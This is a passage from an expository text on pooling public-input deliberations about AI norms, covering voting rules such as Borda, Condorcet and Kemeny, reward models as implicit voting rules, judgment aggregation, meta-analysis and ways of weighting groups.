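| Statement S: agreement in the two opinion groups | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Statement S: score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Statement T: agreement in the two opinion groups | 80%, 30% | 30%, 80% | 55%, 55% |
| Statement T: score | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

S narrowly outscores T in each community, but T wins when the analyst merges the communities. This could be reasonable, since T divides people within each community but not across the whole population. But a developer can't assume that the statements that score highest in every community would also score highest in a merged constitution.

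### Head-to-head winners

Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, proposed instead that an option should win if it would beat every other option in two-way majority votes. Choosing any other option means that a majority would have preferred the one that wins these votes.

This principle conflicts with reinforcement. Young and Levenglick (1977) proved in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* that no rule for choosing winners can satisfy both when there are three or more options. Brandt and colleagues give a proof that needs only nine voters.

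| Group | Ballots, from best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| Six people | Two rank *x*, *y*, *z*; two rank *y*, *z*, *x*; two rank *z*, *x*, *y* |
| Three people | Two rank *x*, *z*, *y*; one ranks *z*, *x*, *y* |

In the group of six, *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*, each by 4 to 2. No option beats both others, but the rule must still select something. Suppose it selects *x*. In the group of three, *x* beats both rivals, so the rule selects *x* again, and reinforcement requires *x* to be a winner when the groups merge. But in the merged group, *z* beats both *x* and *y* by 5 to 4, so Condorcet's principle requires the rule to select *z* alone. If the rule had selected *y* or *z* in the group of six, renaming the options in the smaller group would produce the same contradiction.

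This conflict arises from circles in the head-to-head results. If *x* beats *y* by ten votes in one group and by four in another, it beats *y* by 14 when they merge, so two groups with the same head-to-head winner always keep that winner. An analyst with the ballots can check each group for a circle and, if there are none, need not worry about this conflict when the groups agree. Brandt and colleagues found by computer that a contradiction can occur with as few as eight voters, but we can't infer from this minimum how often real groups run into the problem.

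Choosing at random can reconcile the two principles. A *maximal lottery* assigns a probability to each option so that, on average, at least as many voters prefer the option drawn to any given alternative as prefer the alternative. If there is a head-to-head winner, it gets a probability of 100%. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, show that maximal lotteries satisfy a slightly weaker version of reinforcement, under which any lottery that both groups select must be among those the merged group selects. In the nine-voter example, the group of six gives each option a one-in-three chance and the group of three chooses *x* for certain. The two groups have no lottery in common, so this version of reinforcement allows the merged group to choose *z*.

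*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) applies this idea to judging AI agents: if user groups agree on an evaluator, combining their feedback preserves it. Lotteries could work for a chatbot that answers the same contested question thousands of times, since it could give different answers at set frequencies. They are less suitable for an agent that spends people's money, because those people need to know whether it will ask first.

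### Pooling whole rankings

The conflict also disappears if the merged result is a complete ranking instead of a single winner. John Kemeny proposed measuring the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs of options they put in opposite orders. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking with the smallest total distance from the ballots.

These totals add up across groups, just as points do. If one ranking has the smallest total in both groups, it also has the smallest total when the groups merge, and another ranking can tie with it only by tying in both. So Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings. It also puts a head-to-head winner first whenever there is one. Young and Levenglick proved that it is the only rule that satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings, treats all options alike and lets the majority decide the order of any two options next to each other in the result.

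This guarantee applies only if the groups share an entire ranking. In the nine-voter example, three rankings tie in the group of six, each with a total distance of 8: *x*, *y*, *z*; *y*, *z*, *x*; and *z*, *x*, *y*. The group of three chooses *x*, *z*, *y*, with a distance of 1. Both groups can therefore put *x* first, but they share no complete ranking, and the merged result is *z*, *x*, *y*. With ten options there are more than 3.6 million possible rankings, so two groups will rarely choose the same one.

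Kemeny's rule is also hard to use with a long list. Five options have 120 possible rankings, which a computer can check instantly, but the 75 principles of the American public constitution have more than 10¹⁰⁹. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, note that even verifying a proposed answer can be hard, which makes the result difficult for outsiders to audit. They study simpler methods, such as putting the Borda winner first, deleting it, recounting and repeating. This method satisfies reinforcement for both whole rankings and first place, but it may not put the head-to-head winner first. For a public merger with dozens of options, I would choose a count that participants can check over a guarantee that the head-to-head winner comes first.

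### Different rules and different lists

All these theorems assume one rule and one list of options, both before and after the merger. Groups that deliberated under different procedures usually violate that assumption. If one group eliminated options in rounds and another added up points, they share no single rule *f*, so reinforcement does not apply and an option that won in both groups could lose the merged vote. An analyst who has the ballots can recount both groups under the same rule.

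A recount can't fix a difference between lists. Suppose three people rank *x*, *y*, *z* and two rank *y*, *z*, *x*.

| Option | Points from the three | Points from the two | Borda total | Total without *z* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x* | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| *y* | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| *z* | 0 | 2 | 2 | – |

When all three options are listed, *y* beats *x* by 7 points to 6. If *z* is removed, *x* beats *y* by 3 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Two groups with identical opinions could therefore report different winners because only one organiser included *z*.

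One reason to choose *y* is that nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five people rank *x* last. But *z* comes directly below *y* on every ballot, as it might if it were a clumsier wording of the same norm. If so, those two people's ranking of *x* below both *y* and *z* only repeats their preference for *y*, and the organiser has changed the winner by failing to remove a duplicate.

Switching to another rule only partly solves this problem. Kemeny's rule puts *x* first here with or without *z*, but Boehmer and colleagues report that near-identical options can change its results in other cases. Brandl and Brandt prove that, under mild conditions, any rule that satisfies even the weaker version of reinforcement and is immune to duplicates must use randomness. So the analyst should remove duplicates and then count only the options that every group considered. Even then, a group that discussed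 *z* may have heard arguments that changed its view of *x* and *y*.

The same problem can affect developers that never hold a formal vote. Developers often train chatbots by having people compare pairs of responses, then training a *reward model* to predict which responses they prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that, under ideal conditions, the standard method ranks responses exactly as Borda's rule would. A response scores well if people tend to prefer it to a randomly drawn rival, so its score depends on which rivals the developer sampled. Including many paraphrases of one answer can therefore shift the scores of all the others. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, but someone must then decide what counts as a close resemblance.

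Real reward models don't meet these ideal conditions because they can't give every response an independent score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one response above another even if everyone preferred the other. A developer that pools two communities by training on all their comparisons may therefore override a preference shared by everyone in both. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that alignment methods already implement a voting rule, "often unintentionally". If the developer counted the comparisons openly first, it could check the trained model against the result.

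### Counting groups or counting people

Even a simple vote for or against one norm can give the wrong result if the analyst counts groups instead of people. Suppose three groups of 100 people vote, and the norm gets 51, 51 and 10 votes. Two of the three groups accept it, but only 112 of the 300 people (37%) do.

A position can win a majority of groups with the support of just over a quarter of the people. If 101 groups have 101 members each, it needs only a bare majority of 51 members in each of 51 groups, or 2,601 of 10,201 people.

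Voting theorists study pooling across groups as a two-stage process. In *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting* (2025), an "in-group rule" picks a representative option for each group, and an "over-group rule" chooses among the representatives. The resulting loss is usually measured by *distortion*, which compares the total benefit voters would get from the best option with what they get from the chosen one, in the worst case. Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris (2019), in *The distortion of distributed voting*, found that dividing voters into districts considerably increases distortion, and experiments with real-world data showed the same effect.

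The worst case gets worse with more groups or more options. For *k* groups and *m* options, *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (2023) proves that the distortion of any non-random rule based on rankings grows at least in proportion to *km*². Such bounds come from votes constructed to make the loss as large as possible, so they don't predict the loss in an ordinary merger.

Counting groups can still be right if each is a community with the authority to decide for itself. The result then describes communities, so a developer should report that two of three communities accepted the norm without implying that most people did. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, think people should decide democratically how much each community counts.

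### Linked judgments

Individual ballots show that only 112 people supported the norm. They are less helpful when groups judge several connected items. In this example, everyone agrees that chatbots should refuse to give medical advice if and only if their advice is often wrong and users can't tell when it is.

| | Advice is often wrong | Users can't tell | Chatbots should refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
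| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's answers are consistent, but a majority of the groups accepts each premise and a majority rejects the rule that follows from the two premises together. If each of the three groups has 100 members who all agree with each other, 200 of the 300 people accept each premise and only 100 accept the rule, so pooling the individual ballots produces the same contradiction.

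Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, compare rules for resolving this kind of inconsistency. Under a premise-based rule, the majority's view of the premises implies that chatbots should refuse. Under a conclusion-based rule, only the votes on refusal count, so chatbots should not refuse. Someone who knows the votes can get either result by choosing the rule, so the analyst should commit to a rule before seeing the votes.

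A developer that wants a rule most people will accept should use the votes on the rule itself, while one that has to defend its reasoning in public has more reason to start from the votes on the premises. In this example, though, both premises are factual, so researchers can test how often medical advice is wrong and whether users notice. It would be better to put their findings in the briefing than to settle the facts by majority vote.

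The *median rule* doesn't require anyone to label items as premises or conclusions. It considers only consistent sets of answers and selects the one that matches the most individual answers. Lang and colleagues show that it generalises Kemeny's rule and satisfies reinforcement, which seven of the other rules they examine do not. (The same idea of minimising total disagreement can be used to merge written sets of rules.)

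Duplicates cause problems here too, as a simplified version of an example from Lang and colleagues shows. Of 17 people, six accept both premises and the rule, four accept only the first premise, and seven accept only the second.

| Consistent set of answers | Matches with three items | Matches if the first premise appears twice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept both premises and the rule | 10 + 13 + 6 = 29 | 10 + 10 + 13 + 6 = 39 |
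| Accept only the second premise | 7 + 13 + 11 = 31 | 7 + 7 + 13 + 11 = 38 |
| Accept only the first premise | 10 + 4 + 11 = 25 | 10 + 10 + 4 + 11 = 35 |
| Reject everything | 7 + 4 + 11 = 22 | 7 + 7 + 4 + 11 = 29 |

With three items, the median rule rejects the proposed rule. If the organiser adds a second wording of the first premise and everyone answers both wordings the same way, the median rule accepts the proposed rule.

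### What to request, and what verdicts can still show

An analyst who can speak to organisers in advance should ask for individual ballots on a shared list of options, with duplicate options removed. Groups can still add their own options, as long as everyone also votes on the shared ones. The list should include any premises the organisers expect people to disagree about.

Analysts should link each person's answers with an anonymous code. Halpern and colleagues explain that if everyone compares only one pair of responses, an even split could mean that nobody cares or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to distinguish these cases, but only if the analyst knows which answers came from the same person. With linked answers, the analyst can also check whether the people who accept a rule are the ones who accept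 its premises.

If only verdicts on a norm survive, they still put limits on overall support. The next table assumes three groups of 100 people.

| Groups that accept the norm | Overall support if each group used a simple majority | Overall support if each group used an 80% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 51% to 100% | 80% to 100% |
| Two | 34% to 83% | 53% to 93% |
| One | 17% to 67% | 27% to 86% |
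| None | 0% to 50% | 0% to 79% |

If two of three groups accept the norm, a majority of all participants must support it under the 80% threshold, but not necessarily under simple majority rule. If all the groups accept the norm under different thresholds, support in the merged group will meet at least the lowest threshold.

When groups chose between several options and only the winners were recorded, the analyst needs to know how each group counted its votes. If they all used the same scoring rule on the same list and chose the same option, that option would also win the merged vote. An option that beat every other option head-to-head in every group would also do so in the merged vote. If the groups eliminated options in rounds, an option that won in every group could still lose the merged vote.

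If two groups chose different options, merging their votes may produce a winner that neither chose. Suppose two groups of five both use Borda's rule. The first gives *x* 8 points, *y* 7 and *z* 0, and the second gives *z* 8, *y* 7 and *x* 0. The groups report *x* and *z* as their choices, but *y* wins the merged count with 14 points, against 8 each for *x* and *z*.

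## Pooling by meta-analysis

Meta-analysis needs two numbers from each group, whereas a voting rule needs ballots or at least a record of which option won. The first number is an estimate, such as the percentage who accept a norm. The second is the estimate's *standard error*, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance in sampling. The usual 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

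In community A, 70% of 1,000 poll respondents accepted a norm, and in community B, 40% of 40 panellists did. Counting everyone together gave 69%, while averaging the two percentages gave 55%. Meta-analysis requires the same choice. Its two main models give 69% and 56% because they make different assumptions about why the groups disagree.

### Common effect or random effects

Under the *common-effect* model, all the results estimate a single true value θ, and only sampling error separates them:

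*y*ᵢ = θ + εᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is the result from group *i* and εᵢ is its sampling error. The analyst weights each result by *w*ᵢ = 1/*s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is its standard error, and takes the average:

pooled estimate = Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ

If everyone answered independently, the standard error is 1.4 points for A and 7.7 for B. A therefore gets almost 29 times B's weight, and the pooled estimate is 69%.

The *random-effects* model lets each group have its own true value. Cochrane's *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan*, a set of slides from an organisation that reviews medical evidence, gives it as

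*y*ᵢ = μ + *u*ᵢ + εᵢ

where μ is the average of the true values and *u*ᵢ is the distance of group *i* from that average. The *u*ᵢ have a variance of τ², the between-group variance, and most analysts assume that they follow a normal distribution. The weights become 1/(*s*ᵢ² + τ²). For A and B the estimate of τ is about 20 points, which swamps both standard errors, so the two groups count almost equally and the average is 56%. Its 95% interval runs from 27% to 85%, which is a fair reflection of how little two groups can show.

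*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, reports that many statisticians choose between fixed-effect and random-effects models by asking whether the true values could plausibly be identical. Groups that deliberated under different procedures could not plausibly share the same true value, so random effects is the natural choice, though researchers often don't use it. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used random effects, and in 26 of them the studies may have varied moderately or greatly.

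Even with random effects, the analyst has to choose what μ should represent and leave out the groups that don't fit. The *u*ᵢ can then absorb the remaining differences. If eleven of twelve groups answered a quick poll and the twelfth sat on a two-day panel, pooling all twelve makes μ mostly quick opinion, and adding more groups in the same proportions only makes the estimate of that odd mixture more precise.

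If all twelve members of a small group accept a norm, the usual formula gives the group a standard error of zero and therefore infinite weight. Analysts can avoid this problem by modelling the counts instead of the percentages.

### Four formats of one trial

The figures used here come from the American health trial. They measure how much more each of its four formats shifted the rated importance of medical evidence, on a five-point scale, than reading alone did. Carman and colleagues did not pool the four shifts in this way, and because they rounded their figures to two decimals, the last digits of the pooled result are approximate.

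| Format | Shift | Standard error | Common-effect weight | Random-effects weight | Contribution to *Q* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 0.04 | 0.06 | 22% | 24% | 2.23 |
| Online | 0.14 | 0.05 | 31% | 28% | 0.04 |
| Community | 0.11 | 0.05 | 31% | 28% | 0.15 |
| Panel | 0.27 | 0.07 | 16% | 20% | 4.02 |

*Q* tests whether sampling error alone could produce differences this large. It adds up the squared distances from the common-effect average, which is 0.13, after weighting each one:

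*Q* = Σ*w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − pooled estimate)²

With *k* results, *Q* averages *k* − 1 if there are no true differences. Here *k* − 1 is 3 and *Q* is about 6.45. Chance alone would produce a *Q* at least this high about 9% of the time. That isn't significant by the usual 5% standard, but Deeks and colleagues warn that the test often misses real variation when there are few studies, and that nobody should choose a model by its result.

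The DerSimonian-Laird method, the simplest way to estimate the between-group variance, uses the excess of *Q* over its expected value:

τ² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / (Σ*w*ᵢ − Σ*w*ᵢ²/Σ*w*ᵢ) = 3.45/940 ≈ 0.0037

The square root, τ, is about 0.06, so the true shifts typically lie about 0.06 points from their average. This value gives a random-effects average of 0.13, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.22. The common-effect interval is narrower, from 0.07 to 0.18, because it leaves out any true differences between formats.

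Many papers report *heterogeneity*, meaning variation beyond what sampling error explains, as a percentage called *I*²:

*I*² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q* ≈ 53%

An *I*² of 53% means that about half of the variation in the four results reflects true differences between formats. Deeks and colleagues' rough guide places 53% in both the "moderate" and "substantial" ranges, but they advise against relying on such thresholds. *I*² doesn't measure how far apart the results are. If the trial had been four times as large and had found the same four shifts, *Q* would be about 26 and *I*² would be 88%.

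The *prediction interval* is more useful to someone merging results, because it gives the range in which the true result of one more comparable group or procedure is likely to fall:

μ ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the pooled average, and *t* is a multiplier that grows as the number of results shrinks. If *t* has two degrees of freedom, a common choice for four results, the interval for a fifth format runs from −0.18 to 0.45. Deeks and colleagues use three, which gives −0.10 to 0.37. Either way, a fifth format could plausibly have had no effect, or have shifted people slightly away from evidence, even if the average shift across formats is clearly positive.

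Four results are too few for a reliable prediction interval. *A 7-Step Guideline for Qualitative Synthesis and Meta-Analysis of Observational Studies* sets the minimum at three studies but warns that the interval can be imprecise when there are few. Deeks and colleagues recommend one when there are about five or more. Even the interval for the average depends on the method. An adjustment they describe for the uncertainty in τ widens it to between −0.01 and 0.28, so it now includes zero.

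### The shared comparison group

Carman and colleagues compared all four formats with the same 347 readers, so the four estimates are correlated. If those readers happened to shift less than typical readers would, all four estimates are too high, and averaging them doesn't cancel the error. The ordinary formulas assume uncorrelated estimates, so they understate the uncertainty of the average.

The published standard errors also understate the evidence that the formats differ. Subtracting one format's shift from another's cancels the readers' error, which leaves less noise to explain the gap between 0.04 and 0.27.

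The size of the problem can be roughly estimated from the paper's published effect for all deliberation, 0.55, which is about the sum of the four shifts and has a standard error of 0.18. If the four errors were independent, the standard error of the sum would be only 0.12. The excess implies a standard error of about 0.04 for the readers' average alone, and the sample sizes suggest about 0.03. Allowing for either figure raises *Q* to between 8.7 and 10.4, above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. The interval for the average shift widens to about 0.03 to 0.23, and the prediction interval to about −0.21 to 0.48.

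Even these figures treat people in the same group as independent. Carman and colleagues did not adjust for group membership because they found that members of a group were barely more similar to each other than to other participants. But with only about four panels, they had little chance of detecting such a similarity where it would matter most.

Correlated errors will be common when public input from several groups is pooled. If several panels are each compared with the same national poll, any error in the poll will affect every comparison. An analyst who has the individual answers can model the poll respondents directly as a shared group, and otherwise should ask the organisers for that group's standard error.

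### Explaining the differences with meta-regression

A random-effects model measures how much results vary without explaining why. *Meta-regression* tries to explain it by predicting each result from features of the group:

*y*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ᵢ + β₂*x*₂ᵢ + … + *u*ᵢ + εᵢ

Each *x* is a feature, such as hours of discussion or whether there was a facilitator, and each β is the change in the result that goes with one more unit of that feature. The *u*ᵢ now cover only the differences that the features don't explain.

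The health trial shows how easily this goes wrong. Its four formats lasted 2, 5, 6 and 20 hours, involved 0, 3, 2 and 7 experts, and covered 1, 1, 2 and 5 case studies. The next table reports another new calculation, which fits a separate regression to the four shifts for each of these three features. Each regression has two degrees of freedom left, so chance alone would give an average residual *Q* of 2.

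| Feature used to explain the shifts | Extra shift per unit | *Q* left over | Predicted shift for 20 hours, no experts and one case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of discussion | 0.011 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Number of experts | 0.033 | Less than 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Number of case studies | 0.042 | 1.9 | 0.09 |

Each feature on its own accounts for all of the estimated variance between formats. The number of experts reproduces the four shifts to within 0.01. An analyst who tried only that feature, or only hours, might report it as the explanation for the differences. The three regressions give very different predictions for a long panel without experts, and four formats are too few to determine which is right.

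Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies and cite the usual rule of at least ten studies for each feature examined. By that rule, twelve groups are enough to examine only one feature. A regression with eleven features and a constant would fit twelve results perfectly, whatever those results were. Testing the features one at a time also risks false positives. If an analyst tested one feature from each of the twelve entries in the one-page record described earlier, and none of them affected the results, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 46%, assuming the tests were independent.

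The analyst should choose one or two features of the procedure before seeing the results, and have a reason for each. For a closely balanced norm, whether the group met for hours or days is a good candidate. Each feature also has to vary independently of the community.

Group averages can also hide patterns. Suppose older people object to a norm more often than younger people in every group, but the average age of every group is about 45. A regression on average age will not detect this pattern, but individual answers recorded with each person's age would show it.

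### Converting results to a reference procedure

Once a regression has estimated the effect of a procedure, the analyst can use it to convert each result to the reference procedure:

adjusted result = *y*ᵢ − β(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵣ)

where *x*ᵣ is the reference procedure's value for the feature. Suppose A and B belong to a set of twelve communities, of which six held polls and six held two-day panels, and that support was on average 12 points lower on the panels, with a 95% margin of 11 points. If the panel is the reference procedure, A's 70% becomes 58%, and B's 40% stays as it is. The remaining gap of 18 points is the estimated community effect.

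The margin of error on the 12-point adjustment applies to every converted result. A's adjusted figure could be anywhere from 47% to 69% even if the poll had no sampling error. If the adjustment is too large, the adjusted figures for all six polled communities are too low, and averaging them does not remove the error.

The conversion also assumes that a panel would move every community by the same amount. Estimating separate effects for different kinds of community requires more features, and so more groups. The formula can also produce impossible results, such as −4% when it subtracts 12 points from 8% support. Using log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share in favour, keeps every adjusted share between 0% and 100%.

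### The precedent in environmental valuation

Economists have faced a similar problem when putting a money value on cleaner rivers or protected wetlands. They often ask people how much they would pay, and the answers depend on details of the question, such as whether the payment would be compulsory or voluntary. Since new surveys are expensive, government agencies often use *benefit transfer*, which means applying values from places researchers have studied to other places.

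In a *value transfer*, the analyst carries over an existing figure with little or no change. In a *function transfer*, the analyst uses an equation, often a meta-regression, that includes features of the place, the people and sometimes the survey method. To predict a value for a new place, the analyst enters that place's features and chooses settings for the method, which amounts to choosing a reference procedure.

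Unlike people who merge deliberations, these economists have measured their errors. They make a prediction for a place that already has its own study and compare the two:

transfer error = |predicted value / value from the local study − 1| × 100%

*What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?* (Kaul, Boyle and colleagues, 2013) collected 1,071 such errors from 31 studies. The median error was 39%, so if a local study found that households would pay $50 a year, a typical prediction would be off by about $20. Slides by Kaul and colleagues on the same research give a mean error of 172% and a maximum of 7,496%. Without the 146 outliers, the median was 33% and the mean 42%.

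Part of the error comes from the local studies, which are estimates too. The figures also may not apply to support for norms. An error of 39% on true support of 50% would mean predicting about 30% or 70%, but errors in percentages may well be smaller, because percentages have an upper limit and willingness to pay doesn't. Errors could also be larger, because the valuation studies asked for amounts of money, while public-input projects on AI collect votes, rankings and texts. Nobody has measured how well results from one of these procedures predict results from another.

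Kaul and colleagues found that function transfers were more accurate than value transfers, and that combining several studies tended to reduce errors. In principle, that supports adjusting for procedure. But *Property values and water quality*, a working paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency, found that simple value transfers often did just as well as complicated functions at predicting results the analysts had held back. The best performer was a simple function that adjusted for the water's initial clarity.

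The closest equivalent in a merger of deliberations would be a group's views before discussion. One good measure of those views may help more than a long list of adjustments for format, which is another reason to have every group answer the anchor items before they start talking. This is only an analogy, and it would need to be tested on real deliberations.

Economists also disagree about whether studies must all measure the same theoretical quantity to be pooled in one model. They commonly assume so, but Johnston and Moeltner (2014), in *Meta-Modeling and Benefit Transfer*, tested this on two collections of valuation studies and found strong evidence that estimates of different quantities could share information. An analyst could similarly test whether two response forms follow the same pattern across norms before deciding to model them separately.

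### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Johnston and Moeltner's method is Bayesian. A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, a statement of how plausible different values are, and updates it with the data. A *hierarchical* model does this at several levels at once: people within groups, groups within procedures or communities, and an overall average. The random-effects model is a simple hierarchical model, but it treats τ as known once estimated. A Bayesian version includes the uncertainty about τ in every result.

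Hierarchical models also improve the estimate for each group by borrowing from the others. For a given μ and τ, the best estimate of group *i*'s true value is

μ + (τ² / (τ² + *s*ᵢ²)) × (*y*ᵢ − μ)

When a group's own result is precise, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimate stays near that result. If the result is noisy, the estimate moves most of the way to the average. In the health trial, with τ at 0.06, the estimated shift falls from 0.27 to 0.19 for the panels and rises from 0.04 to 0.09 for the brief format.

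The answer depends heavily on τ, which four formats can barely pin down.

| Assumed τ | Brief format (observed 0.04) | Panels (observed 0.27) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

Analysts will find a large difference or almost none between the effects of the panels and the brief meetings, depending on which they expected at the start. Deeks and colleagues therefore recommend checking how the results change under different priors.

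Evidence from elsewhere could narrow the range of reasonable priors, but there isn't much. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* separates variation between populations from variation between experimental designs, which correspond closely to community and procedure effects. It drew on 70 meta-analyses for populations but found only two suitable studies for designs, with 11 estimates in total. *Competition and moral behavior* isolates the effect of design by randomly allocating participants to 45 experiments that different teams had designed to answer the same question. Even with a standardised analysis, *Q* was 161.5 on 44 degrees of freedom, which makes *I*² about 73%. Because allocation was random, differences between populations can't explain this heterogeneity. This suggests that τ for procedures shouldn't be set near zero, but the experiments studied individual behaviour, so they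 can't establish what τ should be for deliberating groups.

A Bayesian model can also use groups that reported only a verdict. Suppose a group of 100 passed a norm under an 80% threshold. If 75% of the population accepts the norm and discussion changes nobody's mind, a random group of that size would pass it about 15% of the time. If 85% accepts it, the group would pass it about 93% of the time. The verdict is therefore evidence for 85% over 75%, and the model can combine this evidence with percentages from other groups.

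A Bayesian model can't make up for groups that were never consulted. A and B, for example, differ by 30 points, ignoring sampling error. If the prior assumes that community effects and procedure effects are equally large, the model attributes 15 points to each. If it assumes that community effects are typically twice as large, the model attributes 24 points to the communities and 6 to the procedures. In both cases the analyst's assumption determines the whole split, even though the output looks like a finding. Anyone judging a merger of this kind should ask to see the prior next to the result.

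### Averages that represent nobody

A fair objection to pooling is that an average of opposed values may be nobody's view. This can happen when pooling across procedures as well as across communities. The four health formats shifted people's views on whether evidence should come before preferences by 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 and 0.23. The random-effects average is 0.07, which matches neither the two formats that showed no shift nor the panels, which showed a clear one.

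The harm from averaging across groups that disagree depends on what the analyst averages. Suppose 90% of people accept a norm in three communities and 90% reject it in three others of the same size. The average acceptance rate of 50% doesn't describe any of the communities, but it is the correct share for the whole population, which a developer needs to know if it must set one default for everyone. Averaging ratings is more misleading. If half of the people rate a norm 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, the average of 3 suggests indifference even though everyone has a strong view.

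Defenders of pooling reply that analysts can report the spread along with the average. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* recommends estimating what proportion of comparable studies would fall on each side of a threshold that matters. Suppose average support across communities is 60% and τ is 15 points. Under the normal model, a majority would accept the norm in about 75% of comparable communities and at least two-thirds would accept it in about 33%, which is much more useful to a developer than the average alone.

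This answers the objection when communities vary around a middle position, but not when they form two camps. A normal model fitted to the six divided communities, even on the log-odds scale, implies that about 35% of comparable communities would have support between 25% and 75%, yet none of the six does. With so few groups, the analyst can list every result so that readers see the two camps. Deeks and colleagues include not doing a meta-analysis among the options when results point in opposite directions.

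The spread between groups also doesn't measure disagreement within them. If six other communities were each split evenly, their average would be 50% too, but τ would be zero and, with enough participants, the prediction interval would be very narrow. A developer could satisfy most people in the first six communities by giving each one its own default, but in the other six, any default would go against half of the people in each community.

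## Weighting groups of unequal size, quality and reach

The weight given to each group can decide the pooled percentage when the groups disagree. It hardly matters when their percentages are close, such as 60% and 62%, because every weighted average lies between the two.

Suppose that two groups vote on the same norm in the same words. The large group has 1,600 people, who may have met in many separate rooms, and 40% of them accept the norm. The small group has 100 people, and 80% accept it. With weights *w*₁ for the large group and *w*₂ for the small one, pooled support is

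(*w*₁ × 40% + *w*₂ × 80%) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

| Weight | Principle | Large to small | Pooled support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal per group | Communities are equals, whatever their size | 1 : 1 | 60% |
| Fourth root of participants | More people add weight, but less and less | 2 : 1 | 53% |
| Square root of participants | Borrowed from a theory of voting power | 4 : 1 | 48% |
| Statistical precision | More reliable estimates count more | 10.7 : 1 | 43% |
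| Per participant | Everyone who took part has an equal say | 16 : 1 | 42% |
| Population represented | Everyone the groups stand for has an equal say | 1 : 3, if the populations are 1 and 3 million | 70% |
| Quality of deliberation | Better discussion earns more weight | Depends on the scores | 40% to 80% |

The norm wins a majority whenever the small group has more than a quarter of the total weight. If the analyst weights each group by its number of participants raised to some power, the norm wins with any power below about 0.4 and loses with any higher one. The analyst can't determine from the votes which power to use.

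The number of participants mostly reflects the organiser's budget, so counting each participant once can treat residents unequally. If the large group comes from a city of one million and the small one from a region of three million, each participant stands for 625 residents in the city and 30,000 in the region. Treating residents equally therefore requires weighting the groups by population, which gives 70%. This only makes sense if the participants resemble their populations, so a hundred volunteers from a mailing list should not be given the weight of three million people. An AI developer must also decide whether the relevant population is everyone who lives in a place, everyone who uses the product or everyone it affects.

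Precision weights (the inverse variances of meta-analysis) reflect how well each group's result measures opinion in its own community, not how much that community should matter. A random-effects model of the same two results also gives about 60%, but an analyst shouldn't present that figure as a decision to treat the communities as equals.

### Penrose's square root

Weighting groups by the square root of their size has the most elaborate theory behind it. In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British scientist, considered councils in which each state casts a single block vote. A citizen affects the outcome only if their vote decides their state's vote and that vote decides the council's. If a state's *N* citizens vote independently and at random, each citizen's chance of deciding the state's vote is proportional to 1/√*N*. For citizens of all states to have equal influence, each state's power in the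 council must therefore be proportional to √*N*.

The Council of the European Union also once used weights that rose more slowly than population. Kirsch notes in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* that Malta had 3 votes for about 400,000 people and Germany had 29 for more than 82 million. Germany had about 205 times Malta's population and about ten times its votes. The square-root rule would have given Germany about 14 times Malta's power.

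Kirsch also derives the rule another way, which makes its assumptions easier to see. He looks for the weights that bring the council's vote as close as possible, on average, to a popular vote across all the states. The best weight for a state is proportional to the expected margin between its two sides, because a representative who votes with the majority represents the majority minus the people who disagree. How fast that margin grows with the state's population depends on how its citizens vote.

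| How members vote | Expected margin among 100 | Expected margin among 1,600 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently, as if tossing coins | 8 | 32 | 4 |
| With a shared leaning, equally likely to have any strength in either direction | 50 | 800 | 16 |

In the first row, the bigger group deserves four times the weight, as Penrose's rule implies. In the second, it deserves 16 times the weight, so weights should be proportional to size. Kirsch has in mind a common leaning that comes from a strong church or a shared tradition. If that leaning weakens as populations grow, the best exponent on group size can lie anywhere between a half and one. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) concludes that the square-root rule "lacks robustness" because proportional weights quickly do better at matching a referendum once voters' preferences are positively correlated.

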